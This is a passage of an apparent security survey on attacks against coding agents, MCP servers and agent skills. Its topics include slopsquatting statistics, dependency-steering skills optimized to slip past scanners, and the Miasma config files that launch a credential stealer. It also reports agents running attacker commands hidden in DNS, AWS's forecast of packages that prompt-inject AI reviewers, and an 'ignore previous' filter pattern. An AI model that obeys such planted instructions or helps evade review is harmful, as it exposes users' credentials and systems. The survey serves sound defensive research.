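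Another audit on skills.sh describes a setup script that installs version 0.8.2 of an npm package. Because the script installs the package separately from the user's project, the project's lockfile wouldn't check the package's hash or pin the versions of its dependencies.

Hashes are useful only if the installer compares them with the files it downloads. GitLab's April advisory *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) says that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing this check.

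Jia and colleagues recommend that skill developers keep records, similar to lockfiles, of the source repository and fixed version of everything they reuse. If these records also included a hash of every file, users could at least see, before accepting an update, that a cloned skill had changed. When a skill downloads material from a repository while running, its author can specify an exact commit instead of using the repository's current contents. An ordinary web page has no fixed version to specify, so it is safer to keep a reviewed copy of its instructions with the skill.

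Remote MCP servers need a different check, because the user has no package to lock and the operator can change the tools' descriptions. The operator of an email tool could later add an instruction to its description for the model to read a password file and include the contents. To catch this, agent software can store a hash of each description when the user approves the tool, and ask for approval again if the description changes. If harmless changes were frequent, some users would tire of the requests and start approving them without reading.

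That check doesn't cover what a tool returns when the agent calls it. In July 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-10736* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, described an npm package called memtry-cli that installs an MCP server. The server's onboarding tool returns instructions for the agent to search the user's home directory for chat histories, résumés and applications to the startup investor Y Combinator.

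If that text came with the package, a lockfile would only have preserved it. On a remote server, the operator could add similar text months after the user approved the tool. Hashing the replies wouldn't detect the change, because a useful tool's replies vary with the request. Restricting the agent's file access would work better, since an agent that can open only its project folder can't search the rest of the home directory, whatever instructions a tool's reply contains.

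## Coding agents led to install or run malicious code

In most of the attacks so far, a person chose a component that an attacker had tampered with or copied. Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, often choose packages themselves, so an attacker who can influence that choice doesn't need to break into anyone's project. Agents also load settings and instructions from the repositories they work on, so a malicious repository can run the attacker's code even if nobody installs a package.

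### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, usually with plausible names made from parts of real ones. Trying to install one normally gives an error, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent and publishes malware under them.

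In an early experiment, a researcher named Lanyado registered an empty package on PyPI as huggingface-cli, an invented name that models had been recommending. DZone reports that the package received over 30,000 downloads within three months, and that Alibaba had pasted the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of how often models invent package names in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that they had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. Invented names that recur are the most useful to an attacker, and Xygeni (2026) reports that 43% appeared every time when researchers ran the same prompts ten times.

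In April 2026, Churilov repeated the test on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model received the original study's prompts, about 40,000 programming questions split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Churilov extracted the packages named in install commands and imports, and in November looked up every suspect name in the live registries, by two methods and on two days. A name still counted as invented if someone had registered it only after the model produced it.

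| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

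These rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models in 2024. The main change is that DeepSeek, the one open model, did about as well as the others. The models answered from memory, so an agent that searches the registry before it names a package should make fewer of these mistakes, and newer models may too. But the prompts had been public since January 2025, and the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

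All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries would refuse some of them. Finding such names is cheap, since Churilov's whole study cost about $1,160 in model fees.

Attackers don't yet seem to be registering invented package names in bulk. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 had been registered within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. Churilov had accidentally left online, for those six months, an earlier list of the names that all five models invented. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the study was too small to detect an increase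 of less than about tenfold.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a developer's own computer, gives a much higher figure of 21.7%. Over 385 runs, a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented. However, about half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and the classifier flagged them because their registry entries looked suspicious. Some of them, such as skimage and camelot, are the correct names for importing the packages scikit-image and camelot-py in Python. Churilov's first estimates had counted such imports as errors, and removing them was the largest of several corrections that together lowered the rates by about a fifth. If the classifier also counted correct imports as invented packages, 21.7% is too high.

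### Invented names in skills and documentation

A package name invented by a model can spread well beyond the original conversation. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm in January 2026. The name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Nobody had published a package called react-codeshift before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to run it.

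Eriksen traced the name to a commit from October 2025 that added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. Other developers copied the repository, and one translated the skill into Japanese. The empty package Eriksen published had about 74 downloads on its first day, mostly from mirrors and scanners. Such packages usually get no downloads after that, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. That seems likely, although a person following the same instructions would produce the same download record.

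Looking up documentation doesn't necessarily protect an agent either. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 8,265 of these files on the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered. A model may have generated some of the names, and others may have come from typing errors or abandoned projects.

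According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the researchers work for an Israeli startup. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when they ran. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes had all installed the packages. This is stronger evidence than a count of invented names, because agents inside companies ran code that a stranger had just published.

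### Steering an agent with a skill

Slopsquatters rely on package names that models already invent by mistake. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could instead make a model name a package of the attacker's choice, an attack they call dependency steering. The attacker in their study can write or edit a skill and register a package, but can't alter the model or the user's requests. The user installs the skill for its stated purpose and later asks for ordinary code.

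In the simplest version, the attacker adds a recommendation to the skill, for example to prefer `awesome_request` for web requests. The normal choice would be `requests`, one of the most widely used Python packages. Liu and colleagues also built a program that searches for more persuasive wording. One language model writes a short passage in the style of a company security rule, and the program inserts it into a harmless skill. The target model then answers coding requests with the skill loaded, and another language model scores the result. The program runs for ten rounds, saving the approaches that worked and using them in the next attempt.

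The score can combine how fully the target model adopted the package (*T*, from 1 to 10), how innocent the passage looks (*S*, from 0 to 1) and how natural its language is (*F*, from 0 to 1):

score = (α*T* + 10β*S* + 10γ*F*) / (α + β + γ)

For the main experiments, the researchers set α to 1 and the other weights to 0, so the score equaled *T*. They also switched off a rule that penalized any passage containing the package's name. The results therefore show how far an attacker can steer these models when making no attempt to hide the manipulation.

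The table gives the share of test requests for which the model's answer imported, installed or listed awesome_request. The researchers did not use these requests to tune the wording.

| Model | Plain recommendation, model-written requests | Optimized wording, model-written requests | Optimized wording, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
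| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% | 62.1% |

The largest Qwen model was the easiest to steer, perhaps because it was better at following instructions in general. Wording optimized for one model also worked on others. A plain recommendation of requets, a misspelling of the package requests, succeeded at most 14% of the time, probably because the models corrected the spelling. Optimized wording succeeded 61% to 100% of the time. Making the skill longer usually weakened the attack, though the largest model still named the package in 94% of answers.

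The tests were small and the models are old. The percentages imply only about 30 to 80 model-written requests per model, and all five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Liu and colleagues did not test commercial agents, and they measured which packages appeared in the answers, not whether anyone installed them. A current agent might question an unfamiliar package, or look it up and find that it has no users.

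The attack still worked when the researchers split the package's name in two or disguised it as the name of a company protocol, but its success rate fell to zero when they left the name out or gave only its initials. A steering skill must therefore contain enough of the name for a model to reconstruct it, so a reviewer can check for the attack by looking up every package or unfamiliar product the skill mentions.

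### Whether scanners noticed

Existing scanners mostly missed the altered skills. Liu and colleagues tried three tools that look for known patterns in a skill's text. Cisco's scanner and SkillRisk found nothing, and Repello AI's SkillCheck rated the skills low risk. Of four tools that use a language model or another trained classifier, only Snyk's flagged them. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors its behavior, classified all of them as malicious. The researchers give no results for the original skills, so it isn't clear how often Snyk's tool or SandyClaw would flag harmless ones.

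The researchers then gave the program that writes the passages the warnings from the two tools that had flagged the original skill. Snyk's tool found no problem with the new skill, and SandyClaw rated it suspicious rather than malicious. The new skill still steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in 65.5% of tests, down from 89.7%. An attacker who can run a scanner can use it to make an attack harder to detect, as malware authors have long done with antivirus programs.

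### A bait package that an agent adopted

A package's documentation may also be able to steer an agent. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers published bait packages for cryptocurrency developers and praised each one's effectiveness in its documentation. The bait packages contained no malware themselves, but they depended on other packages that stole credentials.

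On February 28, 2026, a developer's project for an automated trading agent added one of these bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, in a commit that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The package installed a dependency, @validate-sdk/v2, which gave the attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers had published @validate-sdk/v2 in October 2025, on the same day npm removed an earlier malicious dependency, and changed the bait package to use it instead, so the bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up.

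Pezo suggests that coding agents may have been the real targets, because the attackers published so many packages and boasted in the documentation for each about how well it worked. There is little evidence for this. ReversingLabs found only two users of the bait, the trading project and a bot that mentioned the package on a forum for AI agents. The commit also doesn't show whether Claude or the developer picked the package.

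### The Miasma attack on Microsoft's repositories

In June 2026, Microsoft's durabletask repository was attacked as part of a campaign called Miasma, after the durabletask package was compromised in May. The campaign had infected at least 113 repositories, according to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026). The attacker added five files to Microsoft's repository. One was a 4.6 MB script that collected credentials, and the other four were configuration files for different coding tools, each meant to start the script.

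| File | Tool | What started the script |
|---|---|---|
| .claude/settings.json | Claude Code | The tool, at the start of a session |
| .gemini/settings.json | Gemini CLI | The tool, at the start of a session |
| .vscode/tasks.json | VS Code, a code editor | The editor, when the developer opened the folder |
| .cursor/rules/setup.mdc | Cursor | The agent, if it followed a written instruction |

Downloading the repository was safe, but opening it in one of these tools could run the script. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the files used a legitimate feature that runs a command at the start of each session. The model did not decide whether to run the command, so even a model that recognized every malicious instruction could not have prevented the theft. In VS Code, the script could run without an AI agent. VS Code normally asks whether the user trusts a new folder, but most developers would presumably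 trust one from Microsoft.

Only the Cursor file relied on the agent to follow an instruction, which was to run the script to set up the project. A setting applied this instruction to every file the developer worked on. Cursor's agent could have refused or asked for permission, but setup scripts are common, so the request would have looked routine.

To hide the commit, the attacker dated it to March 2020, gave it a message about a code change and included a marker that prevents automatic tests from running. A reviewer would probably have been suspicious, because the commit changed no source code. Kurmi recommends that projects require review of every commit, and that developers look for unexpected files of these kinds before opening a repository.

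Nobody has published a count of the victims. One of the 73 repositories that GitHub disabled in response contained the official GitHub step for deploying programs to Azure Functions, a Microsoft cloud service. Workflows that used the step stopped working, and more than 20 developers reported failures within hours.

### Repositories that look clean, and repositories with the wrong owner

A repository can also mislead an agent without containing malware. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports on a demonstration in which Claude Code ran an attacker's command while trying to fix an error in a project. The researchers had stored the command in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of addresses, so a scan of the repository's files would have found no malicious code.

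Attackers who can't break into a popular repository can try to get agents to download a different one. Developers often ask for a project by its short name, such as librepods, and leave the agent to work out which GitHub account owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. An attacker can register an account under the invented name, create a repository with the expected name and fill it with instructions for agents.

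In the researchers' tests of real products, coding tools such as Cursor, Windsurf and Gemini CLI downloaded the planted repository and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, depending on the tool and the type of attack. Assistants such as OpenClaw, which the researchers asked to install a skill, did the same in 40% to 100% of attempts. The exact rates are uncertain because each test had only 10 or 20 attempts. Users can avoid the problem by giving the full address, including the owner's name.

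### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | Invented package name | Steering | Instructions in a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the package exists | No | No | No |
| Approved list of packages | Yes, unless someone approves the malware | Yes, unless someone approves the malware | No |
| Human approval of installs | If the person investigates | If the person investigates | No |
| Isolated execution | Limits the theft | Limits the theft until the code runs elsewhere | Limits the theft if every tool is inside |

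Checking that a package exists is common advice, but it doesn't protect users when an attacker has registered the name, because the package then passes the check. If nobody has registered the name, the install fails harmlessly even without the check. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a recent paper had listed as invented by models and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The user needs tabula-py instead.

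The check is more useful to people who write skills and documentation, because they can find an unregistered name and correct it before an attacker claims it. They need to check the right registry, since 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented in one study belong to real npm packages, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Slopsquatting* (2026). A dependency cooldown would block a package an attacker had just registered, but not one registered months earlier.

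**An approved list** is much stronger. A company can run its own package server, put only reviewed packages on it and have agents install from there. An agent that tries to install react-codeshift or awesome_request gets an error, however persuasive the skill was, because the server, not the model, controls what can be installed. This works only if the agent can't reach the public registries another way.

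The list must also cover transitive dependencies and pin their versions. A reviewer would have found no malware in the code of @solana-launchpad/sdk itself, and the attackers could change what it depended on at any time. Maintaining such a list takes work, and developers will press for quick decisions if their agents request new packages every day. The list would not have stopped Miasma, which installed no package. A similar list of trusted repositories wouldn't have stopped it either, because Microsoft's repositories would have been on it.

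How well **human approval** works depends on what the person checks before approving. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a success at the software company Softjourn, which requires staff to check by hand any package an AI recommends. An engineer looked up a package that a coding agent had suggested, found that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. The agent had invented the package's name, and an attacker had registered that name and filled the package with malware.

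An ordinary confirmation prompt gives much less protection. Before npx installs a package, it shows the name and asks whether to proceed, and Eriksen observes that agents and most people agree. They can judge little from the name alone, especially if it looks right for the task. Vaughan warns that Codex CLI can install packages without asking in its more permissive modes. A rule requiring people to approve installs would not have applied to Miasma. A broader rule requiring approval for every command the agent proposes could have stopped the Cursor instruction, but the other three files started the script without the agent proposing a command.

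**Isolated execution** can limit what malware is able to steal, though it doesn't keep malware out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends running models in controlled containers and dividing the work so that no task combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Of the four remedies, only this one helps against Miasma's automatic files, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the attack. But the developer has to keep every tool inside the container. If they open the same folder in VS Code on their own machine, the script can run there with their credentials.

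Isolation also protects only the environment where the agent works. If a steered agent adds a malicious package to a project, the package goes wherever the project goes, including build machines and the servers that run the finished program. The trading agent in Pezo's account needed access to cryptocurrency wallets, so the malware could have stolen from them even if Claude had written the code in a fully isolated container.

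## Tests of package scanning and network restriction

An approved list of packages is only as reliable as the checks used to compile it. People can't read every new package, skill and MCP server, so companies and registries rely on scanners, programs that examine a component and report whether it looks malicious. Researchers have measured how often scanners miss malware and how often they flag harmless components. The same scanner can do well in one test and fail almost completely in another.

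### What a scanner examines

Static analysis searches a component's files without running them. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, used public collections of search rules to build the static analysis part of a skill scanner. They removed duplicate and unusable rules, which cut the total from 115,209 to 58,674, and graded the rest by severity. Code that sends environment variables elsewhere is rated far more severe than code that reads a standard system folder. Static analysis is fast, but a match doesn't show why the code is there. For example, a deployment tool has good reason to read a credential.

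A sandbox test runs the component in isolation and records which programs it starts, which files it touches and where it connects. In Truong-Le and colleagues' system, an agent works through the skill with dummy data. The agent skips any step that could do harm, such as uploading a credential, but records that the skill included it. The test covers only what happens in that run, so malware that activates only on a certain date or machine can pass.

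A scanner can also check a package's metadata and its publisher's history, including the package's age, whether a new maintainer has just joined, and whether the release has a matching tag in the source repository. These checks would have exposed the malicious agent-framework releases.

MCP servers and skills need a further check because agents act on the text in them. Many scanners use a language model to read that text, which introduces other errors. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), Cisco's MCP scanner raised false alarms because its model evaluated tools' descriptions instead of their code, so it flagged tools with legitimately powerful functions as unsafe.

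### MCP-Guard's three stages

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, tested a system that screens the text passing between agents and MCP servers. It has three stages, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The system searches for fixed patterns, such as `.ssh/` or "ignore previous". This takes about two milliseconds, and a serious match ends the check with a rejection.
2. A small model, trained on examples of attacks, estimates the probability that the text is malicious.
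3. A general-purpose language model answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If it answers "unsure", the system uses the estimate from stage 2. Otherwise the language model's answer is final.

The test set had 2,153 malicious examples and 3,105 descriptions of harmless tools. Xing and colleagues trained the stage 2 model on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They don't state a false alarm rate, but their other percentages imply these counts:

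| System | Malicious items caught (of 432) | Harmless items flagged (of 621) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 168 (38.9%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 406 (94.0%) | 17 (2.7%) |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 (99.5%) | 40 (6.4%) |
| MCP-Scan, a competing scanner | 370 (85.6%) | 1 (0.2%) |

In Xing and colleagues' results, the third stage caught 24 more malicious items but also flagged 23 more harmless ones, although they present it as a way to keep false alarms down. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. With Llama 2 13B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the system flagged 259 harmless items, or 42%.

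These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the training and test examples came from the same collection, and GPT-4 had written many of the attacks. MCP-Scan's results differed greatly between two tests. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. MCP-Scan detected four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The two tests may have used different versions or settings, but more likely the results differed because most of the 120 servers had nothing suspicious in their descriptions.

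### Why most alarms can be false

When malware is rare, a scanner with a false alarm rate of only a few percent can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 1 package in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 packages, it raises an average of about 11 alarms, of which about 10 are false.

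In general, if a fraction *p* of packages is malicious, and the scanner catches a fraction *r* of those and flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless packages. At MCP-Guard's rates, it would raise 64 false alarms for each real one.

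The result changes if malware is more common. The security company Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the registry ClawHub, or about 19 per 1,000. At that rate, the scanner in the example would raise about 28 alarms per 1,000 skills, and 18 of them would be for actual malware.

A false alarm may do little harm if the agent just picks another package. But if a person has to read the code after every alarm, ten false alarms for every real one will tempt them to stop reading carefully.

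### Scanners for skills

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most thorough tests. They collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They then had a language model write more by hiding known attacks in the descriptions and structure of real, harmless skills. They had a coding agent run each new skill in a sandbox and kept the 3,214 whose malicious behaviour they could confirm. For harmless skills, they took 4,000 of the most downloaded on ClawHub.

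The last column of the table applies the arithmetic above to five of the 12 scanner configurations they tested.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms per 1,000 skills, if one is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 235 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 367 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% | 156 |
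| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 21 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 1 |

The scanners that catch most malicious skills would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each real one, while those with few false alarms miss most of the malware. Guo and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the skills themselves, because installing a helper program or asking for an access token can be a normal step or an attack, depending on whether the skill's stated task requires it. The measured false alarm rates may also be too low. ClawHub had already screened the 4,000 harmless skills, and if its screening resembled one of these scanners, it would have removed skills that scanner tends to flag.

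On the 703 skills from real attackers, the ranking was very different. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of them. But two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most told the agent to install a fake prerequisite that delivered ordinary malware. VirusTotal caught nearly all of these, but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials. A company that chose a scanner for its record against recent attacks would be well protected only while attackers kept using the same method.

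Scanners made for packages did no better on skills. Datadog's GuardDog caught 15.4% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

Three tests of Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, produced very different results. Guo and colleagues found that it caught 36% of malicious skills and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues, who tested 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, measured 91% and 55%. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reported 2.5% and 1.1%. The results may differ partly because the teams required different numbers of warnings before counting a skill as flagged.

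Developers can also test their scanner on examples that are too easy. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced a scanner called SkillFortify, which caught 92.6% of malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. Its developers had generated those harmless skills themselves, and warned that real ones would be a harder test. SkillFortify did do worse in *MaliciousSkillBench*, where it caught 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of harmless ones.

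Requiring several scanners to agree doesn't obviously help. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh and found only 33 that all five flagged.

Sandbox evidence has improved results more. When Truong-Le and colleagues combined it with static analysis and a language model's judgement, their system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of the 60 harmless ones. Because only 60 harmless skills were tested, the actual false alarm rate could be from about 4% to 18%. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a related method that checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is switched off and whether the advertised task needs that effect. This addresses the ambiguity that Guo and colleagues identified, but only for behaviour that occurs during the test.

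### How attackers adapt to automated review

Attackers know that scanners will examine what they publish. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026) describes how attackers had changed their methods over the previous year. Several of the changes defeat a particular kind of check.

Some attackers divide malware among several packages. One package holds encrypted data that looks like a settings file, another holds the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches and runs the result. A scanner that examines packages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. Other attackers keep the decryption key on a server, so even someone with all the source code can't read the malicious part.

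To evade sandboxes, attackers make their code check for signs of a real victim before it acts, such as a realistic username, a history of local files or a plausible time since the machine last restarted. In March 2025, attackers put a malicious file in an npm package called typo-crypto. The file downloaded its next stage only when it received a hash that began with 0098273, which a sandbox test would be very unlikely to supply. AWS links that attack, with medium confidence, to the North Korean group that later compromised axios.

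Checking a publisher's history fails if the attacker is patient. Some attackers gain users first, as the cloners on skills.sh did, but by maintaining a useful package for weeks or months. Others never put malicious code in the package itself and instead have it load a script from elsewhere each time it runs. They can later change that script to make every installed copy malicious, without a new release for anyone to scan.

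Broken English, thin documentation and code copied from earlier attacks used to expose many malicious packages, but generative AI has made these signs less common. Attackers can now generate well-documented code and rewrite it for each package, so a scanning rule that matches one version may not match the next.

AWS also warns that attackers are "writing malware for AI reviewers to approve". A comment, a README file or a test could contain instructions for the reviewing model to skip a file or mark the package as safe. This is feasible because a reviewing model is as open to prompt injection as any agent. AWS expects it to become more common but gives no count of cases, so it's better to treat this as a forecast. Attackers can also evade review more subtly. Liu and colleagues' steering skill got past Snyk's scanner after they rewrote it using the scanner's warnings, and Truong-Le and colleagues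 cite a method that disguises malicious code as an ordinary programming mistake. An attacker might also overload the reviewer instead of deceiving it.

A scanner's design affects how much damage an attacker can do by fooling its language model. In MCP-Guard, a "safe" verdict from the language model is final, so an attacker who can induce that verdict gets through even if the stage 2 model assigned a very high probability to an attack. It would be safer to let the language model raise the level of suspicion but never lower it, though this would cause more false alarms. A scanner could also reject any package that contains text addressed to a reviewer, since legitimate packages rarely need it.

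### Detecting theft in network traffic

Some malware will get past review, and a registry may take an hour or more to quarantine it after someone reports it, as PyPI did with LiteLLM in March. But malware that steals data still has to send it somewhere. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could recognize malicious MCP tools from their network traffic alone.

Yuan and colleagues took 139 real MCP servers and had a coding agent insert malicious code into their tools, using 29 kinds of attack. The tools kept their descriptions and still returned correct results. One tool reported the current time while also copying the settings of nearby network equipment. The researchers confirmed that the malicious code ran in each attack.

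ShieldNet sends the machine's web traffic through a local proxy that decrypts it, and also records the raw network data. It turns both into a list of events, such as domain name lookups and requests, and a small language model classifies the list. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on traffic from 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109. The detection rates below are calculated from the false alarm rates and average accuracies they report.

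| Detector | What it examined | Malicious tools caught | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions | About 1% | 4.5% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions | About 1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | About 1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 81% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 82% | 26.5% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | Over 99% | 2.2% |

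The first three could not detect the malicious tools, which looked identical to the originals in everything they examined. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is more informative, though ShieldNet had the advantage of training on similar traffic. The general models often mistook routine messages between containers for an attacker scanning the network. ShieldNet detected three kinds of attack that Yuan and colleagues had left out of its training. Without decryption, however, it flagged 90% of harmless tools.

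About 95% of the test cases were malicious, whereas nearly all of a real agent's tool calls are harmless. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 0.8% of individual harmless runs, so an agent making 1,000 harmless tool calls a day would set off about eight false alarms.

ShieldNet also doesn't block the attacks it detects. In live monitoring, its default setting raised the alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished. A more sensitive setting cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but flagged 16.5% of harmless runs. An alarm after the attack can't prevent the theft of a credential, but an early one gives the owner a chance to revoke it before the thief uses it. The malicious code in the test ran at every call, so the test didn't cover malware that acts rarely or after a long delay. ShieldNet can't detect what a remote MCP server does on its own machines, or damage that involves no network traffic,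 such as deleting files.

### Restricting connections and isolating credentials

A simpler measure, which does not require recognizing malware, is to list the addresses an agent needs to contact and have a firewall block every other connection. The March LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, and the agent-framework malware used webhook.site. Few agents would have either address on their list, so the malware would have collected credentials but been unable to send them out.

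The firewall has to run outside the agent's process, and preferably outside its container or machine, because malware with the agent's permissions could switch off a restriction that the agent enforces. It should also block internal addresses the agent doesn't need, such as the one from which the agent-framework malware requested cloud access tokens. Domain lookups need limits too, since malware can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

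Stolen data can still leave through an allowed address, as it did through Postmark's in the postmark-mcp case. If an agent is allowed to upload to GitHub, an attacker can make it upload to the attacker's repository. A separate list of allowed addresses for each tool helps, because a tool that only reads local files needs no network access. But Yuan and colleagues point out that someone has to write the right policy for every server in advance. Developers also seem to have neglected network restrictions. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (*MCP-DPT*, 2026) sorted existing MCP defences by the part of the system they protect and found that most focus on tools, with persistent gaps in the network, the software supply chain and the application that runs the agent.

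An operator can also keep malware from stealing a model provider's credential by storing it in a broker, a separate program, rather than in the agent's environment variables. The agent sends its requests to the broker, which adds the credential and forwards them to the provider. Malicious code in the agent's process can still send requests through the broker for as long as it runs, and those may cost money or expose data. But it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere for months.

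The broker must run under a different user account or on another machine, since the agent-framework malware also searched the environment variables of other processes. The broker also becomes a valuable target. The LiteLLM proxy, a broker of this kind, became one in October. A broker should therefore have few dependencies, all locked, and shouldn't be updated automatically the day a new version appears.

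When a tool needs its own credential, the aim is to make that credential less useful to a thief. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey unrelated to MCP-Guard, describes a design in which a central registry issues each credential only when an agent needs it and limits it to a single purpose. If malware is already running, the limit on purpose helps more than the timing.

### Software bills of materials

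After an attack, a company has to find out which of its systems installed the malicious version. A software bill of materials lists every component in a piece of software, including transitive dependencies, with version numbers. A company that keeps one for each system can search them all for LiteLLM 1.82.8 in minutes and start replacing credentials on the machines that had it. Without these lists, it has to ask every team, and some won't know they have LiteLLM because another package installed it.

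AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* describes a program that automatically identifies malicious packages in public registries and alerts customers whose running software contains them. According to the same source, registries often remove such packages only after developers have downloaded them.

A bill of materials can't prevent the first infection. On the morning of March 24, an accurate one would have listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 with nothing to suggest that it was malicious. The list also doesn't show whether the malware ran or which credentials it could reach.

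A software inventory is useful after an attack only if it covers what was installed at the time. A list made later won't include a malicious version that a server installed in the morning and replaced that afternoon, so companies need to keep dated copies or installation logs. A list made from a project's own files would have missed Callum McMahon's infection, because his code editor installed the MCP server separately. Agents that install packages and skills as they work create the same gap many times a day, and conventional inventory tools miss most of what skills depend on. For an agent, the record has to come from the machine where it runs, with an entry for each installation or download.

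## ThinkTrap, AgentDoS and guardrail attacks: requests that exhaust a service

Scanners and network monitors look for malicious components, but an attacker may not need one to exhaust an agent's resources. A single request can be enough, and so can text on a web page that the agent reads. The attack can create extra work for the language model, the agent's own code, or the safety filter that checks the agent's actions.

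### Why long answers are expensive

A model reads a whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass to write each token of its answer. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server also has to keep intermediate results for the whole text in memory until the answer is finished. A prompt of 20 tokens can therefore occupy expensive hardware for minutes if the answer is long enough. A model stops when it produces a special end marker, so several attacks try to delay that marker.

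Li and colleagues count sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible, among the first attacks of this kind. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

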